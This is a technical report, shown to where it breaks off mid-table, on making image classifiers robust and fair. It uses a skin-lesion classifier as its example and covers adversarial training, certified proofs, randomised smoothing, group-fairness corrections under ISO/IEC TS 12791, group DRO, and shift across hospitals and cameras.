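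A program that produces proofs can have bugs. On a set of 200 problems with small vision transformers, one program reported a proof for every problem, while the next best managed 123. Ladner and colleagues note that the set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known errors, so it may not expose false proofs. The same program gave 10 incorrect answers on other problems, compared with one from the overall winner. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a network whose score is extremely close to the threshold. The organisers eventually want programs to output proofs that other software can check.

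The runner-up, Vibecheck, came within 3% of the winner's score. Its makers built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, so developers may soon find it much easier to get a second tool and compare results.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds an attack to every round of training. For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD to find changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for weights that minimise

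average over images of (highest loss for any change within ε)

Ten steps of PGD need ten extra passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The trained classifier is usually much harder to attack, but its robustness isn't guaranteed, because PGD only approximates the highest loss.

Certified training also includes calculated bounds in the loss, so that the finished network is easier to prove stable. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that one of the contest's organisers trained with recent methods and describes as state of the art:

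| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks easily exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Protecting a network against changes of 8 levels therefore lowers its ordinary accuracy by nearly 40 points, and robustness is still proven for only about a third of the images. The wide network seems less robust than the standard one at 2/255, but the time limit may explain this. Depending on how the undecided images would turn out, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network.

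Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without tracing bounds through the network, so it works for much larger models. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest label. A small change to the original photograph can only slightly change which noisy copies are likely, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share *p* of noisy copies would get the winning label, that label is stable for any total change smaller than

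σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 90% give a radius of 0.32. This would let an attacker change a single value by up to 82 levels. But a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and if the attacker spreads the same total change evenly, each moves by only a fifth of one level.

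More noise widens the guarantee but hides detail that the network needs, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Smoothing is also slow, because the system has to estimate *p* by running the network on many noisy copies. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample agree, the radius that can be guaranteed with 99.9% confidence is at most about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to 0.95. The guarantee covers the majority vote, so it would not apply if a clinic ran the network once per photograph to save time.

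### Wider gaps between categories

Adversarial training does not protect all categories equally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels:

| Category | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 93% | 67% |
| Cat | 65% | 17% |

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each category, so uneven data cannot explain the gap.

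Automobiles and cats are categories, not groups of people. The lesion classifier's categories are "malignant" and "benign". If adversarial training affected malignant lesions as it affected cats, it would reduce sensitivity far more than specificity, and the difference would again barely show in overall accuracy.

The same mechanism could affect skin-tone groups. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) identifies distance from the decision boundary as the link between fairness and robustness. Suppose the toy classifier gives a typical cancer a score of 0.3 on lighter skin and 0.15 on darker skin. A budget of 0.06 can lower either score by 0.18, which leaves the first at 0.12 but pushes the second to −0.03. The paper's main finding is about the opposite intervention. On several vision tasks, models trained to have equal errors across groups were easier to attack. Developers who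 change a model to improve fairness or robustness should therefore repeat both tests and report accuracy under attack for each group.

Xu and colleagues' correction gives more weight and wider safety margins to categories on which the network is doing badly. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes later methods that adjust attack strength for each category, train directly for the worst category, or trade robustness between similar categories.

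These corrections probably narrow the gap between categories, but the evidence is mixed, and nobody has shown that they reliably close it. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that Xu and colleagues' method worsened results on the better categories, and reported better results with its own. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) judged the fairness of such networks "still not satisfying". *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method can make an unfair robust model fair with two more passes through the training data, without losing overall accuracy. But *FERD* (2025) still describes large gaps between categories as an inevitable result of making models more robust. Each paper promotes a new method, so its authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses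 of earlier ones.

Shah and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least robust categories in 22 models from RobustBench. They scored each category by how far the model's confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the next most likely one. "Cat" was the weakest category in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. These models had been trained for robustness in several different ways, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the images themselves. More robust models also tended to have larger gaps, but the measure may exaggerate this trend. It subtracts the lowest category's score from the highest, so doubling every score doubles the gap even though the ratio between the scores stays the same.

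Adversarial training can also help disadvantaged groups during an attack. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), attacks widened the difference between groups in how often a model gave a positive answer, and adversarial training removed 86% to 90% of that increase. Adding a limit on the difference during training halved the remaining increase, but lost 3 to 5 points of the accuracy that adversarial training had gained under attack. Tightening the limit eventually reversed the gap in equality of opportunity, so the group that had been ahead fell behind. A developer who controlled only the share of positive answers could miss this reversal.

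### Whether to require these guarantees

The case for requiring worst-case tests is strongest where someone would gain from an error, for example by getting a banned image past a content filter or a false claim past an insurer. That person will look for the model's weakest point, and average performance under random noise reveals little about it. Article 15 of the AI Act lists inputs designed to cause mistakes among the threats that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. Proofs have the further advantage of covering every change within the budget, including faint sensor noise that no tester thought to simulate.

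Most failures in a clinic, however, do not come from small changes to each pixel. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a mole has a value of 90 and the skin pixel beside it has a value of 200. If the nurse's hand shifts the picture by one pixel, some values change by 110, far outside a budget of 8. Even a perfect certificate for that budget does not cover the shifted picture, blur or a new camera. In Taori and colleagues' ImageNet results, resistance to artificial corruption barely predicted performance on new photographs, which is another reason not to assume that one kind of robustness brings another.

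As in the blur test, a stable answer can be wrong. Robust training protects against an attacker who may not exist, and if it lowered the lesion classifier's overall sensitivity by 10 points, the classifier would miss another 100 of the 1,000 cancers in the test.

It therefore seems reasonable to require strong attack tests where attackers are plausible, but not to require per-pixel certificates for all classifiers. In most clinics, makers would do more good by putting the same effort into blur, lighting and camera changes.

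Proofs can still be useful for natural changes if developers describe those changes realistically. If dimmer light lowers both values in the toy classifier by the same amount *t*, the score becomes 0.3 − *t*, so the label stays the same for any *t* below 0.3. This limit is three times the one for independent changes because the proof no longer has to cover patterns that dimming cannot produce.

The contest includes two attempts at this. One covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. It also gives each pixel its own range, which allows many pictures that no camera movement would produce. The other uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several programs solved all 72 of its problems, finding 64 proofs and 8 errors. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If a generator for skin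 images had never learned what glare on dark skin looks like, a proof for the lesion classifier would not cover that glare.

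## Reduce unequal performance between groups

The lesion classifier finds 90% of the cancers on lighter skin and 75% on darker skin, so it fails two of its makers' acceptance criteria. Clause 6 of TS 12791 lists techniques they could try. In the final draft, ISO/IEC includes these:

| Technique | What the makers would do |
|---|---|
| Better data collection, additional sources | Photograph more cancers on darker skin |
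| Up-sampling and down-sampling | Show the network rare images more often, or use fewer of the common ones |
| Data augmentation | Add altered or synthetic images |
| Constraints and dual objectives | Build a measure of bias into training |
| Regularization | Stop the network from fitting its training images too closely |
| Decoupled classifiers | Train a separate classifier for each skin-tone group |
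| Adversarial approaches | Penalise the network if its output reveals skin tone |
| Model selection | Train many versions and compare both accuracy and bias |
| Changed decision thresholds | Refer lesions with lower scores |
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained model | Continue training on a clinic's own images |

The clause lists these as examples and does not rank them. It recommends selecting techniques at the start of a project. Early planning helps because several techniques need group labels on the training images. But the right choice depends on why the model misses these cancers, and the makers will not know that until they have tested the model.

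### A different threshold for each group

The quickest correction needs no training. Suppose the makers lower the decision threshold for darker skin only:

| Darker skin | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 88% |
| Cancers found, out of 200 | 150 | 176 |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| False alarms, out of 1,800 benign lesions | 180 | 360 |
| Precision | 45.5% | 32.8% |

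The model finds 26 more cancers but also raises 180 more false alarms, about seven for each extra cancer. The gap in sensitivity shrinks to 2 points, and the model now meets every criterion except the blur limit, which needs a new test. The change is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which seems likely for melanoma. But all the extra referrals go to patients with darker skin, and the model is no better than before at distinguishing their malignant lesions from benign ones.

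The clinic would also have to record every patient's skin tone, whereas the makers needed it only for testing. If a nurse puts a patient in the wrong group, the patient gets the wrong threshold. The makers should choose the new threshold using images outside the test set.

In the final draft, ISO/IEC states that increasing decision thresholds tends to give more people positive outcomes. This is confusing because the reverse is true for the lesion classifier, which flags fewer lesions and misses more cancers when its threshold is higher. The statement would be correct for a bank that lends to everyone whose predicted risk of default is below the threshold. The edition that ISO/IEC published in October 2024 has the same clause headings, but developers should check whether it kept the statement before relying on the statement.

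### Levelling down

The makers could also close the gap by raising the threshold for lighter skin until sensitivity there falls to 75%. The model would miss 120 more cancers on lighter skin and find no more on darker skin. This is levelling down, and an algorithm can choose it without anyone intending to. Suppose the higher threshold raises specificity on lighter skin from 90% to 96%:

| Change | Sensitivity, lighter skin | Sensitivity, darker skin | Overall accuracy |
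|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% | 89.7% |
| Lower threshold for darker skin | 90% | 88% | 88.2% |
| Higher threshold for lighter skin | 75% | 75% | 92.8% |

Levelling down gives the highest accuracy because most lesions are benign, so the 432 false alarms it avoids outnumber the 120 extra cancers it misses. An algorithm that must equalise sensitivity and otherwise maximise accuracy would therefore choose levelling down, the worst option for patients with cancer. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this combination of goals as the cause of levelling down. Some methods worsen one group's results explicitly, and others do so as a side effect.

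Equalising performance between groups commonly makes image classifiers worse for at least one group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that large vision networks typically achieved equal performance by getting worse on the better-served group, and in practice they often got worse on both. This summary of its findings comes from *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images.

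Zong and colleagues think equality between groups matters most when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds. For diagnosis, they suggest judging a model by its results for the worst-off group, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. By that rule, a model with 75% sensitivity in both groups is no better than one with 90% in one group and 75% in the other. The first model would also fall short of the makers' minimum of 85% overall sensitivity. A more direct safeguard is to report each group's sensitivity and specificity before and after any correction.

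Developers can also train a model to perform more equally across groups, but they need to choose the right measure. The final draft gives an example of a dual objective, which is to reduce the loss while maximising the average "impact ratio", normally a measure of demographic parity. The lesion model's ratio is already 92%, and flagging 30 more benign lesions on darker skin could raise it to 100% without finding any more cancers.

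### Showing the network rare images more often

Up-sampling and down-sampling are meant to change what the network learns. The makers divide their 50,000 training images into four groups by skin tone and diagnosis: 36,000 benign and 4,000 malignant on lighter skin, and 9,500 benign and 500 malignant on darker skin.

To balance the groups by down-sampling, the makers would keep 500 images from each and discard 96% of the collection. With up-sampling, they would keep every image and draw a quarter of the training images from each group. Each picture of a cancer on darker skin would then appear about 25 times in 50,000 draws. Because those pictures come from only 125 patients, the network would train on each patient's cancer about 100 times and could memorise it.

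Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested both approaches on two image datasets that researchers often use for this problem. CelebA contains faces of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and most of the training birds are on the background that matches their type. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination such as "blond man":

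| Training method | Group labels on training images | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Up-sampling the rarer category | No | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Up-sampling the smaller groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Down-sampling the larger groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Worst-group loss | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% |

Down-sampling did well with only 1,387 faces from each of the four groups, in total about 3% of the CelebA training set. It was also several times faster than the other methods, and its results stayed stable during long training. Up-sampling did best when the researchers stopped training early. They recommend trying down-sampling first, though the differences between the methods that use group labels are mostly within the margin of error.

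Up-sampling can lower accuracy when the rare images look very different from the rest. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on small photographs in ten categories. In five categories, 95% of the pictures came from one source, and in the other five, 95% came from another. On a balanced test, ordinary training reached 79.4% accuracy and up-sampling reached only 78.6%, because the network fitted the few repeated pictures too closely. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) found that methods for reducing bias become much less effective when training data are scarce. The makers' pictures of cancer on darker skin are scarce too.

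Some developers try to get round this shortage with synthetic images. A generative model trained on real images can produce new ones with a chosen diagnosis and, if the training images are labelled by group, a chosen group. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) applies this method to tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses synthetic X-rays whose features developers can control finely.

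For the lesion classifier, a generator could combine what it learned from many cancers on lighter skin with what it learned about darker skin, which repeating the same 500 pictures cannot do. But if none of the 125 patients had a melanoma on the sole of the foot, the generator would have no reliable basis for generating an image of one. The makers would still have to test the classifier on real patients' images.

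### Training on the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), looks for the weights that minimise

highest value, over all groups *g*, of (average loss on the images in *g*)

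During training, the algorithm keeps shifting attention towards the groups with the highest current loss.

Suppose the lesion model's average loss is 0.7 on cancers on darker skin, 0.3 on cancers on lighter skin and 0.1 on benign lesions. The average over all 50,000 images is 0.122. Halving the loss on darker-skin cancers would lower that average by only 3%, to 0.1185. But it would halve the worst group's loss, which is what group DRO minimizes, so group DRO gives this improvement much more weight.

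At first the method failed on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. The errors on rare groups appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large weights, a form of regularization that prevents a perfect fit:

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
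|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary with strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO with strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

The penalty made ordinary training worse. When the network could no longer fit every example, it stopped fitting the rare groups first, because they hardly affect the average loss. TS 12791 lists regularization as a standalone technique, but these results suggest that developers should use it only if they also give small groups more weight.

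With group DRO and the strong penalty, average accuracy was within about 1.5 points of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy in the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. To address this gap, developers can add *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of images in the group and *C* is a constant they choose. This addition would be about 8.5 times as large for the 500 darker-skin cancers as for the 36,000 benign lesions on lighter skin.

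### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a network calculate numbers, called features, from the image, and the last layer combines them into a score. A network that relies on a shortcut may still calculate the right features but give them too little weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks misled by the backgrounds of bird pictures had still learned to recognise the birds. A network trained on data in which 95% of the birds matched their background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. Even when every bird in the training data matched its background, removing the backgrounds from the test pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

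To correct this, developers keep the earlier layers, discard the last one and fit a new one on a small separate set with equal numbers of images from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each. Only the small set needs group labels, so the method is useful when labels are expensive.

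It has also had a test on skin lesions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used a public collection in which nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them and no malignant lesion did. To complete the groups, they pasted patches into some of the malignant pictures. These are the shares that the model classified correctly:

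| | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65% | 99% |
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 96% |

Among lesions without a patch, sensitivity rose by 21 points and specificity fell by 17. A lower decision threshold might have had much the same effect without retraining.

The shortcut also remained. Maps of the parts of the image that affected the output still highlighted some patches. Le and colleagues found features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch instead when there was one, and a new last layer cannot separate these two responses. The retrained model was also more accurate with a patch than without one in both categories, which would be odd if it ignored patches. Perhaps it had learned to tell the pasted patches from the real ones.

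### Separate classifiers, or none of the group information

Wang and colleagues compared two opposite ideas, using a version of their ten-category test in which half of the categories were mostly in colour and half mostly in greyscale. One idea is to give the network separate classifiers for each group, as in the decoupled classifiers of TS 12791. The other is to remove all trace of the group. A second network, the adversary, tries to identify the group from the first network's features, and training rewards the first network for preventing this. (This has nothing to do with adversarial examples, which alter the image.)

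| Method | Accuracy on the colour test | Weighted average precision on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Up-sampling | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Removing group information | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Separate classifiers, own group's only | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added together | 92.0% | 76.3% |

The CelebA column covers 34 features such as smiling, with weights that give women and men equal influence.

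Separate classifiers for colour and greyscale pictures helped only when the researchers added their scores together. Each classifier was trained on unbalanced data. The colour classifier, for example, was trained on few colour pictures of the categories that were mostly greyscale. Adding the scores let each classifier make up for the other's gaps. This method also works without identifying which group a new picture belongs to, so a clinic could use it without recording skin tone. The classifiers shared every layer except the last, because splitting the whole network would have left too few images to train each part.

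On CelebA, separate classifiers always helped when at least 80% of a feature's examples were of one gender. With a milder imbalance, having fewer training examples for each classifier could outweigh the benefit. Up-sampling did better there, probably because the dataset is large and pictures of women and men are fairly similar.

Removing group information lowered accuracy on both tests. Useful features often carry group information, so removing it damages them. A network trained only on colour pictures had no bias to learn, yet a simple classifier could use its features to tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Similarly, a lesion classifier may well need to account for skin tone to judge how unusual a mole's colour is. The removal was also incomplete, as a new classifier could still identify the group 78% of the time after adversarial training, down from 99%.

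### Choosing which version to keep

Training involves many settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights and when to stop. Developers usually train dozens of versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set. This choice can matter more than the technique. Three of the studies trained the same kind of network on the same data in the ordinary way, but got very different worst-group accuracy:

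| Ordinary training in | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 41.1% | 60.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 46.9% | 74.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 85.5% |

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 87%, the same as in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues. But ordinary training reached about 80% in Idrissi's tests and only about 41% in Sagawa's, so the advantage of group DRO shrank from 46 points to 7. A company that reports a large improvement may have tuned its new method more carefully than the one it was compared with.

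This kind of selection requires group labels on the validation images. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method (averaged across image datasets and two text datasets). They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. If the makers of the lesion classifier can't label skin tone in all their images, they should therefore start with the validation images.

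There is a partial substitute. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared ways of choosing when to stop training without group labels, on six datasets of images and text. The table gives the average loss of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible choice:

| Rule for choosing | Loss |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst category | 1.8 points |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 points |
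| Highest AUC | 8.4 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

For the lesion classifier, the first rule means taking the lower of each version's sensitivity and specificity, then keeping the version for which that figure is highest. This can miss gaps between skin tones. A version with 90% sensitivity on lighter skin and 75% on darker skin has the same overall sensitivity in this test as one with 87% on both, so they would rank equally under the rule.

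### What large comparisons found

*Change is Hard* also tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 models in all. Whether a method helped depended on what was wrong with the data. To find out why, the researchers rebalanced the training of either the last layer or the earlier layers and measured the change in worst-group accuracy:

| Problem in the training data | Last layer rebalanced | Earlier layers rebalanced |
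|---|---|---|
| A misleading link, as in CelebA | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| One category is rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| One group is rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| One group is missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The methods are good at correcting how a network uses its features, but they do little when the network has not learned the right features for a group. In a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. In a collection from Boston, ordinary training scored 68.6% and the best of the other methods 68.7%. Healthy X-rays make up only about 10% of the Stanford collection, so giving them more weight can correct many errors. They make up about 40% of the Boston collection, where the main problem is that some groups of patients have few images.

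In the lesion training data, cancers are rare, darker skin is less common and skin tone is linked to the diagnosis. Rebalancing would therefore probably raise sensitivity, but it might do so for everyone and leave much of the gap between groups. It would also lower precision, since *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst category.

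Zong and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical datasets, two of them of skin images, to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives, including up-sampling, group DRO, separate classifiers and several ways of removing group information. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training, whether tested on the same source or a new one. However, the rule for selecting models could substantially affect performance for the worst-off group.

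This is good evidence against expecting any one method to work everywhere, but doesn't prove that none ever works. Several of the datasets had only a few hundred scans, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The main measure was AUC, which would not improve if a method found more cancers on darker skin simply by raising all the scores for that group.

Most of these comparisons used networks that are small by current standards. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on a broad collection of images, and add a new last layer for their own task. Rebalancing that layer then takes very little computation, but the layer can use only the features that the foundation model already calculates. The choice of starting model also matters. In *Change is Hard*, models pre-trained on labelled images mostly did better for the worst group than models pre-trained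 without labels.

*FairMedFM* (2024) described work on measuring and reducing unfairness in medical foundation models as still in its infancy. Its benchmark covered 17 datasets and 20 models, 11 of them for classification, but only three correction methods for classifiers. In 2025, researchers found gaps between groups in a vision-language model for chest X-rays, which is a reason not to assume that a larger model has solved the problem.

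### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

A correction that works on the developers' own test images may fail on images from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals (*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*).

At the original hospital, networks trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Group DRO and adversarial removal of group information could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC. This seems to contradict both MEDFAIR and the colour test, but Yang and colleagues measured missed disease at a decision threshold and looked at the best versions from a large range of settings, while MEDFAIR compared AUC under fixed selection rules.

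For the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease had larger differences in calibration, so the same score meant a different chance of disease in different groups. Shifting one group's scores would produce the same pattern, which suggests that part of the reduction in the gap was equivalent to giving each group its own threshold.

At the other hospitals, networks that had been more accurate in Boston were still more accurate. Fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic:

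| Relation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative: smaller gaps in Boston went with larger ones elsewhere | 5 |
| Weakly positive (correlation below 0.5) | 3 |
| More strongly positive | 8 |

The correlation between models' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked very well. For gaps between white men and Black women in detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation was −0.50, and the fairest models in Boston tended to be among the least fair elsewhere.

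A gap can reopen because a new hospital affects groups differently:

new gap = old gap + (worse-off group's loss − other group's loss)

One network trained at Stanford wrongly labelled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Similarly, the lesion classifier's new threshold might give 90% sensitivity for one group and 88% for the other. If another clinic's camera lowered these by 3 and 12 points, the gap would grow from 2 points to 11, and the corrected model would fail the same criterion as the original.

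Yang and colleagues found that the networks that stayed fairest at new hospitals were often those whose features contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex. Developers can use this finding to choose between versions of a network without training any of them to remove that information. They keep each version's features fixed, train a small classifier to predict a patient's group from them, and prefer the version whose classifier is least accurate.

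The makers of the lesion classifier should use this, at most, to choose between versions that already meet the acceptance criteria. The tests at new hospitals covered only X-rays, and skin tone is visible in every picture of a mole. The makers would still need to measure sensitivity for each skin-tone group at each new clinic and set the thresholds again if the gap has returned.

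## Make the classifier hold up under new conditions

Resetting the threshold at each new clinic can rebalance missed cancers and false alarms, but it cannot recover detail lost in a blurred photograph. The standards offer little help with this. ISO/IEC TS 12791 lists techniques for treating unwanted bias, but ISO/IEC's draft on robustness, 24029-3, covers only assessment and lists no techniques for improving a model that fails.

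The European drafts don't yet fill this gap, because prEN 18281 covers only evaluation and DIN lists no draft of the robustness part of prEN 18229. Developers therefore have to rely on research, which shows that a few remedies work well and many do not.

### Altering the training images

A network that has trained only on sharp photographs can come to depend on fine detail that blur removes. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, with the same labels, so that the network has to find features that survive the changes. A weakness of simple augmentation is that networks tend to memorise the particular alterations. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, try to prevent this by making the alterations much more varied:

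1. Apply one to three random operations, such as rotating or shifting, to the original image. Do this three times to get three altered images.
2. Blend the three, pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original, again with a random weight. This keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations might not.
4. Make a second altered version in the same way, and penalise the network if its predictions for the original and the two versions differ.

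The loss becomes

ordinary loss on the original + λ × JS

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average. Suppose the lesion model gives the original a 0.8 probability of being malignant, and the altered versions 0.8 and 0.6. JS is then about 0.02. If the second altered version gets 0.2 instead, JS is about 0.17, so the penalty is roughly eight times as large.

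On ImageNet-C, the test with 15 kinds of artificial damage, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. Its error on undamaged pictures also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlapped with the test, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, so the network had not simply practised on the test corruptions. In a separate experiment on small photographs, they added the parts of the method one at a time:

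| Training | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% |
| Random chains with the penalty | 14.7% |
| Blended chains without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Blended chains with the penalty | 11.2% |

The makers of the lesion classifier have different priorities from benchmark designers. They know that clinics take blurred photographs, so they should include realistic blur in training and keep another kind of change for testing. They also need to choose operations that don't change the correct diagnosis. Hendrycks and colleagues show that swapping colours can make one species of bird look like another, and uneven colour is one of the signs of melanoma. The makers should also blur benign and malignant images at the same rate. If they blurred only the 500 scarce images of cancer on darker skin, the network could learn to treat blur as a sign of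 cancer.

AugMix's results come from artificially damaged images, and in Taori and colleagues' tests, performance on such images was a poor guide to performance on new photographs. But on Miller and colleagues' tissue slides, heavy augmentation made accuracy at a new hospital less erratic.

### Pre-training on more varied images

The first large gains on new photographs came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which differences had helped. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used for classification, and the loss.

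To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the network trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels.

They then did the reverse, and took the captions away from a collection known to produce robust models. This was a set of nearly 15 million varied Flickr photographs:

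| Training on the Flickr photographs | ImageNet | Average on changed test sets |
|---|---|---|
| With captions, as in CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then simple category labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The labels in the second row came from searching the captions for category names, which gave usable labels for only 11% of the photographs. The model trained on them was still about as robust, for its accuracy, as the one trained on captions. Differences in the prompts or the loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause, and that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

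The experiments are convincing about captions but less so about diversity, because the Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet in many respects and the researchers did not vary diversity alone. Both Flickr models were also far less accurate than CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Training images also have to vary in ways that matter for the task. A web collection may contain millions of photographs of chairs from every angle but few close-ups of moles on dark skin. Without further training, CLIP's accuracy was below 30% on two specialised tasks, recognising land use from satellite images and animals from wildlife cameras. A lesion classifier built on a model like CLIP would still need training images covering many clinics, cameras and skin tones.

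### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

That further training can undo much of the benefit, as it did for the version of CLIP in *The Geometry of Robustness*. A simple way to avoid most of this loss is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call the method WiSE-FT:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

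With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The table gives results for a large version of CLIP:

| Model | ImageNet | Renditions | ObjectNet | Average of five changed test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 89.0% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 85.3% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
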